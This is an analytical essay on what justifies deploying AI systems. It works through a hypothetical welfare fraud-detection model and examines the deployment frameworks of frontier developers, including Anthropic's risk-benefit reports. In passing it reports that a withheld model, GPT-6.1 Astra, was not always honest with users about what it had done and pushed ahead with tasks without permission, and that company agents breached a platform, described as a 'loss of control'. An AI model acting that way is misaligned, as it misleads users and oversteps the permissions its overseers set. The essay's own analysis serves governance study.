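# Normative standards for deploying AI systems, and what impact assessments and alignment evaluations contribute to them

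## What it takes to justify a decision to deploy

A normative standard for deploying an AI system is a condition that the deployment must meet to be justified, together with reasons for that condition. Philosophers, lawyers, safety engineers and regulators have proposed many such standards. Most require one of four things: that the benefits outweigh the harms, that the risk is acceptably low, that the deployment respects the rights of each person affected and can be justified to each of them, or that the organization deploying the system has the authority to do so. The need to justify a deployment arises both for a welfare office that buys a fraud-detection tool and for a company about to release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day.

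Government agencies and frontier developers already assess AI systems before deploying them. In 2019 Canada required government agencies that use an algorithm to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured record of the algorithm's expected effects and of the measures against harm (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022, *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*). Frontier developers run alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers, its users or some stated set of values require. Some critics object that impact assessments are only descriptive, and others that the norms behind alignment evaluations are too thin to justify a decision. Whether either objection is fair depends on what a justification has to contain.

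### The decision and its alternatives

A decision to deploy an AI system is a choice to use it for a particular purpose in a particular setting over the alternatives, which always include not using it. The decision concerns a specific use of a model rather than the model in general, since the same language model may be fit to summarise a claimant's file but unfit to rule on the claim. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), which proposes machine-readable licences, defines a deployment by the model, its data, the actions it can take, the role of humans in the loop, the shutdown controls and the intended use, all relative to a jurisdiction.

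More than one body may have to decide whether to deploy a system. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the EU's AI Act, defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for private non-professional use. One body can be both, but the two roles involve different knowledge. The provider decides with an "intended purpose" in mind, which is the use it specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that developers often lack information about how customers will use a system, and that deployers may not recognise that their uses carry different risks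 from those the developer had in mind.

Public authorities can intervene before or after a system is deployed. The Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, from recall, which returns a system to the provider or disables it once deployers have it. Lawsuits come later still. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

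Deployment also comes in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), internal deployment, where employees use a model for practical work, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance. During training, when the model's alignment is less certain, OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring; as access widens, it has to rely more on alignment and system-level controls. A justification for one stage therefore does not transfer to the next, because the next stage removes some of the containment on which the earlier argument depended. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) uses "deployment" in a more local sense, to mean adopting a tool in a user's own setting, which involves deciding in turn whether to pilot it, whether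 to go ahead, how far to scale it and when to retire it.

Decision-makers can easily overlook the alternatives to an AI system. NIST notes in its *Manage* guidance that such a system may not be the right solution for a task, and it advises organisations to consider viable non-AI methods. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), commenting on the framework's second draft, had pressed for more substantial guidance on whether to build or deploy at all. The comparator is the alternative against which a decision-maker judges the system. For a tool that replaces human work, it will usually be the people now doing the job. NIST calls such a human baseline necessary but difficult to systematise, because machines carry out tasks differently from people.

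A frontier model may be compared with the model before it. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of why OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests: it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. If the alternative had been to release nothing, OpenAI would have had to judge from the same results whether the model was good enough, which is harder than judging whether it had got worse.

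### A benefits agency that screens for fraud

In a hypothetical example, a public benefits agency receives 10,000 applications a year, of which 200 are fraudulent. It is considering a model that would flag 400 of the 10,000 for investigation.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Honest | 280 | 9,520 | 9,800 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The model catches 60% of the fraud (120 of 200). Only 30% of its flags are correct (120 of 400), and it flags about 2.9% of honest applicants (280 of 9,800). It sorts 96.4% of all applications correctly, while never flagging anyone would sort 98% correctly. Investigating 400 applications chosen at random would on average find 8 frauds and trouble 392 honest people, so the model looks very good compared with random selection. The table does not show how the model compares with the agency's caseworkers.

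### Standard, evidence and procedure

People who defend a deployment tend to conflate the standard, the evidence, and the procedure. The standard is the condition the deployment has to meet. The evidence is whatever supports the claim that the deployment meets the standard. The procedure is how someone with the power to decide reaches a decision.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) separates the standard for deployment, the evidence that a system meets it, and the procedure the developer follows. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.) The standard is a risk threshold, T. The evidence comes from evaluations in which a red team, a group employed to break the safeguards, tests them, and from a model that turns the findings into an estimate of risk. The procedure consists of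 three policies. The developer does not deploy an assistant with an estimated risk above T; it goes on testing after release, drawing on black markets and social media as real attackers would; and it repairs the safeguards or restricts access before the estimate passes T. A critic can challenge the standard, the evidence and the procedure separately. For example, a critic might argue that the red team was weak, that T was far too high, or that nobody will really restrict access to a profitable product.

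Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. This procedure establishes who decides, but not when they ought to refuse to deploy. ITPro lists four outside evaluators that have signed agreements with OpenAI: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, for instance, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Outside evaluation should make the measurements more credible, but even a perfect measurement of deception would not determine how much is acceptable.

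Different bodies can supply different parts of the justification. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that states decide how severe various impacts are and how much risk of them to accept, while developers must demonstrate safety. States would then need enough expertise of their own to check developers' claims.

The separation is less clear for standards that count a deployment as justified only when the right body has authorised it in the right way, because facts about procedure are then part of the standard. On the other views, a flawless procedure can still end in an unjustified deployment. The benefits agency may consult widely and collect every signature, and the model will still flag 280 honest people.

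### The argument in three premises

Practitioners seldom write their case for a deployment out in full. The following is a reconstruction of the form it has to take if the conclusion is to follow:

1. Deploying system S in setting C has effects E.
2. Deploying S in C is justified if condition N holds.
3. E satisfies N.

Therefore, deploying S in C is justified.

The first premise is factual. Before deployment it is a forecast, so E will normally be a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, measured against a comparator. "Effects" must be read broadly enough to include who made the choice and how they treated the people exposed to it, because standards of authority depend on those facts. The second premise is the normative standard, and the third applies it, sometimes by arithmetic and sometimes by judgment.

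The "if" in the second premise makes N sufficient for deployment, whereas many published rules state only a necessary condition. The policy of not deploying an assistant above threshold T is one example. An assistant below T meets that condition but might still be useless, or unlawful for its purpose. Such a rule can justify a refusal by itself, but not a deployment.

N can also take different forms. In Saparning's scheme, each deployment receives five scores, for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In high-risk settings every score must reach its own threshold, so excellent auditability cannot make up for poor control. For low-risk administrative uses, a regulator may instead use a weighted total, which allows a high score to offset a low one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly distinguishes rights conditions,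 which no gain elsewhere can offset, from aspects of performance that are open to trade-offs. Saparning leaves the thresholds to each jurisdiction, so the scheme, though formal, does not itself supply the most contestable part of its second premise.

Facts about the system do not determine N. Suppose one official at the benefits agency thinks deploying the model is justified if it catches at least half of the fraud and flags fewer than 5% of honest applicants. The model meets this standard, since it catches 60% of the fraud and flags 2.9% of honest applicants. A colleague thinks deployment is justified only if most of the people the model flags are guilty, and the model fails this standard because only 30% of them are. The two officials agree on every number in the table, so more testing would not resolve their disagreement.

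*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a comparable case from hiring. An employer accurately forecasts which applicants will stay in the job, takes a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence, and rejects an applicant on that basis. This involves three separate steps: applying a pattern in a population to one person, attributing a quality to that person, and choosing what to do about it. Accuracy in predicting retention does not justify the last two. Coston and colleagues find a problem in the first premise itself. Developers often train models of reoffending on records of re-arrest, and a model that predicts re-arrest well may predict crime badly. Similarly, if the agency's records had counted honest mistakes on the form as fraud, the table above would be wrong regardless of the standard for deployment.

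The two charges now have exact meanings. A method is *descriptive* if it supplies premise 1 but not premise 2. Holmes and colleagues call their own method "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It gathers the concerns of staff, managers and affected people, such as whether a rail operator's hiring tool creates rework or shifts liability onto frontline workers, and turns them into things an evaluator can observe. A descriptive method fails only when someone presents its output as a verdict. Saparning's complaint that existing tools never settle whether a system may operate is a general form of this charge.

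NIST's framework is nearly descriptive in this sense. NIST says it "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and tells organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no established guidelines exist. It says the decision to deploy should rest on a contextual assessment of trustworthiness and of relative risks, impacts, costs and benefits, but not how to weigh these factors. The one exception is that where risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk. This supplies part of a second premise, and it is fairly uncontroversial because it covers the cases people are least likely to disagree about.

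A method is *thin* if its premise 2 is too vague or too little defended to decide contested cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a fair candidate. In it, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model if the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, is above "acceptable" levels. The framework counts more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident as severe harm. But it specifies no probability of such an incident that would make the risk unacceptable, and it leaves the finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold partly to "holistic judgment". However, OpenAI also commits to documenting why it accepts a given model's risk and what might overturn that reasoning, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. OpenAI's reasons for deploying a model may therefore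 be better than the public wording of the standard suggests.

A precise standard can still be thin. A developer could announce that T is one death per million users and so decide every case it can measure, but if it gave no reason for that figure, a person who thought it ten times too high would have no reason to defer to it. Whether a standard is too thin also depends on the case. OpenAI did not need an exact line to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, since the model had regressed. But in the same blog post, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as normal course and said the model would not have been good for users. An outsider cannot easily tell how far the decision rested on a safety standard and how far on a standard of product quality.

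"Thin" already has another meaning in moral philosophy. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams contrasted thick ethical concepts with more abstract ones that later writers call thin. "Cruel" is thick because calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it, while "good" is thin because it evaluates a thing but conveys very little about what it is like. Williams's distinction concerns the vocabulary of a standard, and the one drawn here concerns its power to settle disputes, so a standard can be thick in one sense and thin in the other. "Never treat claimants cruelly" uses a thick concept, but it is a thin standard for the benefits agency if officials cannot agree whether freezing a payment for six weeks is cruel. "It is right to deploy the model only if it saves more money than it costs" uses the thin word "right", but it would settle many disputes, provided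 someone had defended it.

### Who has to prove what

The evidence often leaves it unclear whether deploying a system would meet the normative standard. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. One rule permits use unless somebody shows that the system is harmful, while another prohibits use until the system's proponent shows that it is justified. Two people who accept the same standard and the same evidence can still disagree about deployment because they assign the burden of proof differently.

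The wording of a form can make deployment the default. Coston and colleagues object to checklists built around whether a team has completed every step before release, because such checklists "adopt a 'deploy by default' framing" that may encourage practitioners to brush concerns aside. They prefer to ask first whether an algorithmic model is appropriate in the setting at all.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues explicitly for putting the burden of proof on AI developers. It draws on Judge Weeramantry's dissent when New Zealand sought to continue the *Nuclear Tests* case. He reasoned that where damage may be irreversible, it is logical to reverse the burden, since the party threatening the damage may hold most of the information about it. The benefits agency has a similar advantage in information, because only it sees the case files. The harm it threatens is less clearly irreversible,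 since it can correct many wrongful flags, though perhaps not before a family has missed its rent. The paper also sets out a weaker reading of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious threat permits restrictive measures but does not require them. Regulators could then act before harm was proven, but developers would not have to prove safety until a regulator demanded it.

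Some developers already accept part of this burden. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic's tests found no definitive evidence that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant capability thresholds, but the company could not rule out that further testing would find it, so it released the model under a stricter safety level. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent. Doubt led both companies to add safeguards, but they still released the models. Saparning would let doubt block the deployment itself. In safety-critical settings, it requires the lower end of each score's confidence interval to clear the threshold, so a score of 80 with an interval from 70 to 90 fails a threshold of 75.

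The main objection to reversing the burden is that the existing practice never had to pass the same test. If the agency's caseworkers wrongly stop 500 honest people a year (another invented figure) to find the same 120 frauds, then demanding proof only from the model protects the worse method. NIST similarly warns that an inability to measure a system's risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. A burden of proof also needs a stated level of confidence. No developer can prove the absence of all harm, so without a stated level the requirement is either an outright ban or a formality. It seems reasonable for that level to rise with the severity of the possible harm and the difficulty of undoing it, which would put a much heavier burden on the release of a frontier model than on a fraud filter that one office can switch off.

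Some evidence comes only from use. The EU's AI Act allows for this through "testing in real-world conditions", a temporary trial outside the laboratory that does not count as putting a system into service if the provider meets the Act's conditions. The benefits agency could run a milder test, with the model running silently alongside its caseworkers for several months and nobody acting on its flags. That would show whether the model makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers. To learn how much hardship a delayed payment causes, the agency would still have to ask people whose payments its caseworkers already delay.

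## Benefits that outweigh harms

Under the net-benefit standard, a deployment is justified if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and no available alternative would do better. "Expected" here means that each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Governments have long judged roads, vaccines and pollution limits in roughly this way.

The best argument for the standard is that refusing to deploy a system also harms people. If an official rejects the benefits agency's model to spare the 280 honest people it would flag, the agency keeps its caseworkers, who in the earlier example wrongly stop 500. Another argument is that an institution makes many such decisions, and if the losses fall on different people each time, always choosing the option with the greatest net benefit should leave almost everyone better off in the long run. In a welfare system, though, the losses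 may well fall on the same people every time.

### Whether the system works

A system that does not do its job has no benefits to set against its harms. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that researchers and policymakers debating AI ethics often ask whether a system is fair or well aligned while assuming that it works. They sorted known failures into four groups: attempts at impossible tasks, such as reading criminality from a face; engineering faults; breakdowns after release when conditions change; and vendors' overstated claims about what their products could do.

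Later evidence supports the complaint. In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, Sankin and Mattu (2023) checked 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a later reported crime of the predicted type. A case in Amsterdam is closer to that of the benefits agency. The city built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, corrected it for bias, and tested it on real applications (MIT Technology Review, *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, 2025). The model flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at identifying which applications to investigate, and the city dropped it.

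Users' impressions are a poor substitute for such a trial. In 2025, METR ran a randomised experiment in which 16 experienced software developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Newer tools may well save time, but a deployer that relies on user satisfaction as evidence of benefit could make the same error.

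### The weight on a wrongful flag

The benefits agency's model does work, in the sense that it finds 15 times as many frauds as random selection would. Whether it does more good than harm takes a further step, which a simple formula makes explicit:

net benefit = (TP − w × FP) / n

TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of wrongful flags, and n the number of cases. The weight w is the harm of one wrongful flag relative to the good of one correct flag. If w is 0.2, five wrongful flags cancel out one detected fraud.

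The agency's model makes 120 correct and 280 wrongful flags in 10,000 cases. If w, the harm of a wrongful flag relative to the benefit of catching a fraud, is 0.2, net benefit is (120 − 56) / 10,000, or 0.0064. This is as good as catching 64 frauds per 10,000 applications with no wrongful flags. If w is 1, net benefit is (120 − 280) / 10,000, or −0.016, and the agency would do better to flag no one. Net benefit is zero when w is 120/280, about 0.43. Data can show how long payments stop and how many families miss their rent as a result, but not how many missed rents are as bad as one undetected fraud, so the agency's records can't show whether the true weight is above or below 0.43.

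Medical statisticians have a method for eliciting this number, w. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) starts from the probability of disease, p, at which a doctor would be undecided about treating. Treating a patient then brings an expected good of p and an expected harm of (1 − p) × w. Because the doctor is undecided, the two are equal, so w = p / (1 − p), the odds of disease at the threshold. A doctor who would order a biopsy once the risk of cancer reaches 10% has a w of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and so accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer.

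An official can likewise say how likely fraud must be before the agency should freeze a stranger's payment. That likelihood is p. A w of 0.43 corresponds to a p of 30%, which is also the share of the model's flags that are correct (120 of 400). Anyone who sets p above 30% should reject the model as the agency proposes to use it. The official who wanted most flagged people to be guilty had in effect set p at 50% and w at 1.

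A full decision curve analysis recalculates TP and FP for each value of p, since a doctor who needs more certainty would treat fewer patients. It then plots the model's net benefit over a range of p, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. If the model has the highest net benefit at every value of p that reasonable doctors hold, they can agree to use it without agreeing on w, though somebody still has to decide which range is reasonable. The formula also leaves out the cost of investigations and the honest people who are afraid to apply. An analyst can add a term for each, but must then choose a weight for it.

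### Compared with what

The flip at 0.43 applies when the alternative is to flag nobody. The table adds other options, all with invented figures, and gives TP − w × FP per 10,000 applications.

| Option | Frauds found | Honest people flagged | w = 0.1 | w = 0.3 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Caseworkers | 120 | 500 | 70 | −30 | −380 |
| Model, 400 flags | 120 | 280 | 92 | 36 | −160 |
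| Model, 100 highest scores only | 60 | 40 | 56 | 48 | 20 |
| Investigate everyone | 200 | 9,800 | −780 | −2,740 | −9,600 |

With these figures, the model with 400 flags beats the caseworkers at every positive w, so a vendor could truthfully claim that it improves on current practice whatever one's values are. But at w = 1, it only replaces a very bad practice with a bad one. At w = 0.3, the 400-flag version is better than doing nothing, but the agency could do better by acting only on the 100 highest scores. The extra 300 flags find 60 more frauds and trouble 240 more honest people, which is worthwhile only if w is below 0.25.

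The model's advantage over the caseworkers depends just as much on how the caseworkers actually perform. If they found 90 frauds and wrongly stopped only 150 people, the model would be better only when w was below 30/130, about 0.23. An agency that has never measured its caseworkers' errors therefore can't tell whether the model is an improvement.

Some laws now require this kind of weighing. California Privacy Protection Agency rules that took effect in January 2026 require a business to assess the risks before it uses automated technology to make significant decisions about people, for example on jobs, loans or housing. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing personal information if the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits to the consumer, the business, other stakeholders and the public. Colorado's privacy act has a similar requirement. The business does the weighing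 itself and counts its own gains as benefits, and the rules set no value for anything like w. But they do make the business write down both sides of the comparison, which is useful to a regulator who later wants to dispute it.

### Marginal and absolute risk

For frontier models, much of the dispute about what to compare a deployment against concerns other developers. Marginal risk is the risk a deployment adds to what would exist anyway, and it can be small even when the total risk is alarming.

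Suppose ten developers each have a model with an independent 10% chance of giving some attacker decisive help. The chance that at least one model does so is about 65%. If one developer withdraws its model, the chance falls to about 61%, so each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds only about four percentage points. Those ten contributions add up to only about 40 points, which leaves much of the 65% unaccounted for. Marginal risk, the risk one model adds given the others, is the right quantity for a developer that is deciding alone and can't influence the rest, but it is a poor guide to whether the ten together are acting acceptably.

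Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, is the most developed attempt by a frontier company to deal with this problem. The policy is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks, meaning harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which must contain a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether and why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. The policy doesn't specify how large the benefits must be, whose benefits count, or how to compare them with a small chance of catastrophe, so Anthropic has to make these normative judgments in each report.

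If the industry-wide risk from systems like Anthropic's is high and the company relies partly on the argument that its own contribution is marginal, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits come from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The Trust's trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is limited.

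### Why Anthropic gave up a unilateral standard

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The company dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. Its main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

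Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Governments had acted slowly. The company also might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, as the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports the additional justification that the old policy created perverse incentives.

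The critics make two complaints. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects to the substance. In a list of the company's failings, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he includes the new policy because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology queries very aggressively. That list is evidence of good faith, but it doesn't answer either complaint. A developer that drops a commitment before having to sacrifice much for it also makes its next one less credible, and a net-benefit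 calculation should count that loss.

If rivals would carry on regardless, and if Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the industry safer, then pausing could cause more harm than it prevents. This collective-action argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, but both conditions are empirical claims about other companies. The argument also assumes that the risks from other AI systems don't depend on what Anthropic does. The policy calls those risks "unavoidably posed", but they partly depend on Anthropic's actions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's own August report describes how it speeds up the field: rivals train on its models' outputs, its research spreads, and its success attracts investment. Rivals that are behind also push harder, thezvi adds. If Anthropic's deployments make other developers' models arrive sooner, Anthropic should count some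 of the supposedly background risk as its own.

Anthropic's influence on rivals can also count in its favour. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of its policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denies that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because developers' choices change the size of the risk. He is right that developers have more options than deploying or not deploying. They can also deploy later, to fewer people or with stronger safeguards. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to lead in capability so that it can set an example makes others race too, which does more harm than good if the example is not good enough. And if other companies followed Anthropic in making an absolute commitment, they may also follow it in giving one up.

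Anthropic has retained some commitments that depend on its competitors' behaviour and apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress by automating research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This makes sense on a marginal view, because without a rival model almost all of the risk comes from Anthropic. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions. Neither commitment covers the case Anthropic uses to argue for the change, in which competitors are close behind and careless. In that case, the company promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

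### How the Risk Reports weigh benefits

The latest report found is the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a more capable internal model, Model 2. It does not plan to release that model, but it is not slowing development broadly.

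According to thezvi's summary, the report's case for benefits rests mostly on Anthropic's record of responsible conduct: the company delayed and restricted the release of Mythos Preview, refused to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, supported safety legislation, and published a good deal of information about models and their risks. Anthropic concludes that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test. It acknowledged that the balance could shift as its systems grow more capable, according to a Benzinga article carried by Webull.

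The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the same structure. Its benefits section argues that staying at the frontier lets the company promote especially valuable uses of AI, make safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt, and inform governments with some authority. The examples include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and more than 10,000 scientists who had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days. The report then concludes, in one short paragraph, that because the risks are low, development and deployment to date pass "a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to provide such benefits. That paragraph contains no estimate of the size of the benefits, no equivalent of w, and no level of risk at which the conclusion would change.

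Anthropic states the benefits and risks and gives a verdict, but it doesn't show how it weighed them. This is defensible as long as the risks are low. An official who is sure that w is below 0.1 doesn't need to calculate the point at which the verdict on the agency's model would change. Anthropic itself notes that its argument may have to rely more on the benefits section if risks rise. Since February, it has raised its estimate of one of the main risks by one step.

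The comparison's scope is a more serious weakness. It weighs only catastrophic risks, leaving other harms to other policies, against benefits that include ordinary goods such as cheaper software for charities. A full account would include ordinary harms too. The benefits also come from Anthropic being a leading company, so they can't show whether releasing a particular model was right. A company could pass such a test overall and still release a model that does more harm than good.

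### Who bears the harm

Net benefit is a total, so it does not depend on who suffers the harm. Suppose that 200 of the 280 honest people whom the agency's model flags live on half the median income. A frozen payment will probably hurt them more than it hurts the other 80, but the formula gives all 280 the same weight.

Economists reply with equity weights. The *Green Book*, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, describes one method, which divides the median income by the household's income and raises the result to the power of 1.3. A pound lost by a household on half the median income then counts about 2.46 times as much as a pound lost by one on the median. If the Treasury's method is extended to wrongful flags, using the same factor, the 200 poorer applicants count as 492. If the other 80 have median incomes, the weighted total is 572, and the verdict changes at w = 120/572,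 about 0.21, instead of 0.43. An official who put w at 0.3 would now reject the model.

Equity weights are a good reply to the complaint that the standard ignores poverty, but they don't help much when the problem is the pattern of errors. After Amsterdam had corrected its model for one bias, the live trial showed another, this time against women and Dutch nationals, and weighting by income would not have detected it. An analyst can give extra weight to any group, but someone must first know which groups to look at. Weights also don't answer the deeper objection, which is the basis of rights-based standards, that one person's claim may not be open to being outweighed by other people's gains at all.

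### Goods without a common scale

The formula needs a single number to relate the good of a detected fraud to the harm of a wrongful accusation. Some philosophers doubt that such numbers always exist. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and some third option is better than one but not the other. Suppose an official can't rank saving £5,000 of public money above or below sparing an honest family a humiliating interview. If the two were exactly equal in value, a saving of £5,100 would be better than sparing the family, but the official probably still couldn't rank them.

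The usual reply is that the agency has to choose anyway, and its choice implies a weight. If it adopts the model with 400 flags when the alternative is to flag nobody, it acts as though w were below 0.43. This is useful to know, but an implied weight only describes what the agency did, and a coin toss would have implied one too. Decision curves reduce the problem because officials need only agree on a range for w. If the range of reasonable weights includes the weight at which the decision changes, the net-benefit standard can't settle the matter, and the decision has to rest on something else, such as who is entitled to make it. Measuring benefit as money, welfare or human capability changes what goes into the total but still leaves different goods to compare.

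### Probabilities nobody knows

Unlike the agency, which can count its errors in a pilot, a frontier developer has no comparable record for the events it fears most. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report breaks the path to a catastrophe with a novel biological weapon into steps and gives a probability range for each: 1–10% that a given actor makes a serious attempt, 1–10% that an attempt succeeds, and 5–20% per decade that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range. thezvi thinks even the high end is too low, given the history of state weapons programmes and laboratory accidents.

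The standard way to handle such a spread is sensitivity analysis, which varies the uncertain inputs to see whether the verdict changes. Anthropic says that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages upwards of hundreds of billions of dollars. If that figure is $200 billion a year, the high estimate of 1 in 50 per decade comes to about $40 billion a year and the low one to about $100 million. Only the part of that risk that Anthropic's models add belongs in its calculation, and nobody knows how large that part is. A plausible figure for the benefits could easily fall between the two ends, in which case the verdict would depend on a number nobody can supply. That is useful to know, but it doesn't justify a deployment. Some people conclude that risks of this kind should be limited directly, without weighing them against benefits.

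Sensitivity analysis also covers only the inputs somebody thought to include. Anthropic's assessment of misalignment examines eight specific pathways to catastrophe, and thezvi objects that ruling these out doesn't rule out everything else. Even the capability estimates rest partly on opinion. In early 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February determination about this threshold relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because most of the tests had become too easy for the models.

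### Deciders who gain from deployment

A company that weighs the benefits and risks of its own product has an interest in the result. Anthropic has raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and has filed to go public. Thezvi comments on its cost-benefit conclusion, "They would think that." He also expects that a developer would change one of its thresholds if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. The standard is more vulnerable to such an interest than most because it depends so much on weights and guesses. Small, sincere adjustments to several inputs can reverse the conclusion.

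The evidence from Anthropic's conduct is mixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company's August report disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while the biological-weapons filters were off. A company that wanted only to look safe would be unlikely to volunteer that. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reports that Anthropic activated part of its safety policy shortly before its IPO. That would be an awkward time to draw attention to risk, though activating part of a policy need not mean giving up any revenue.

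Outside review is the obvious remedy, and Anthropic's rules for it are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers must have no close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who see the report almost unredacted and publish their disagreements. However, Anthropic requires a review only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. The Trust can also request one, but according to thezvi it did not for the August report. A reviewer's disagreement also doesn't block a deployment.

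Review has worked best so far on questions of fact. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found the survey of 16 employees, a kind of weakness that an interested party might not stress. But METR's review did not cover the case for benefits. A reviewer with the right expertise can say that a risk estimate is too low, but has no special authority over how much risk other people should bear for the sake of better medicines or a safer industry. Before that part of the determination could be checked, Anthropic would have to publish the weights it gave to benefits and harms, so that the people who bear the risk could dispute them.

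## Risk low enough to accept

An acceptable-risk standard limits the risk that a deployment may impose, whatever its benefits. Suppose the benefits agency adopts the rule that no honest applicant may face more than a 1% chance a year of a wrongful flag. The model with 400 flags would fail even if it caught every fraud, because that chance is 2.9%. The version that acts only on the 100 highest scores passes, at 0.4%.

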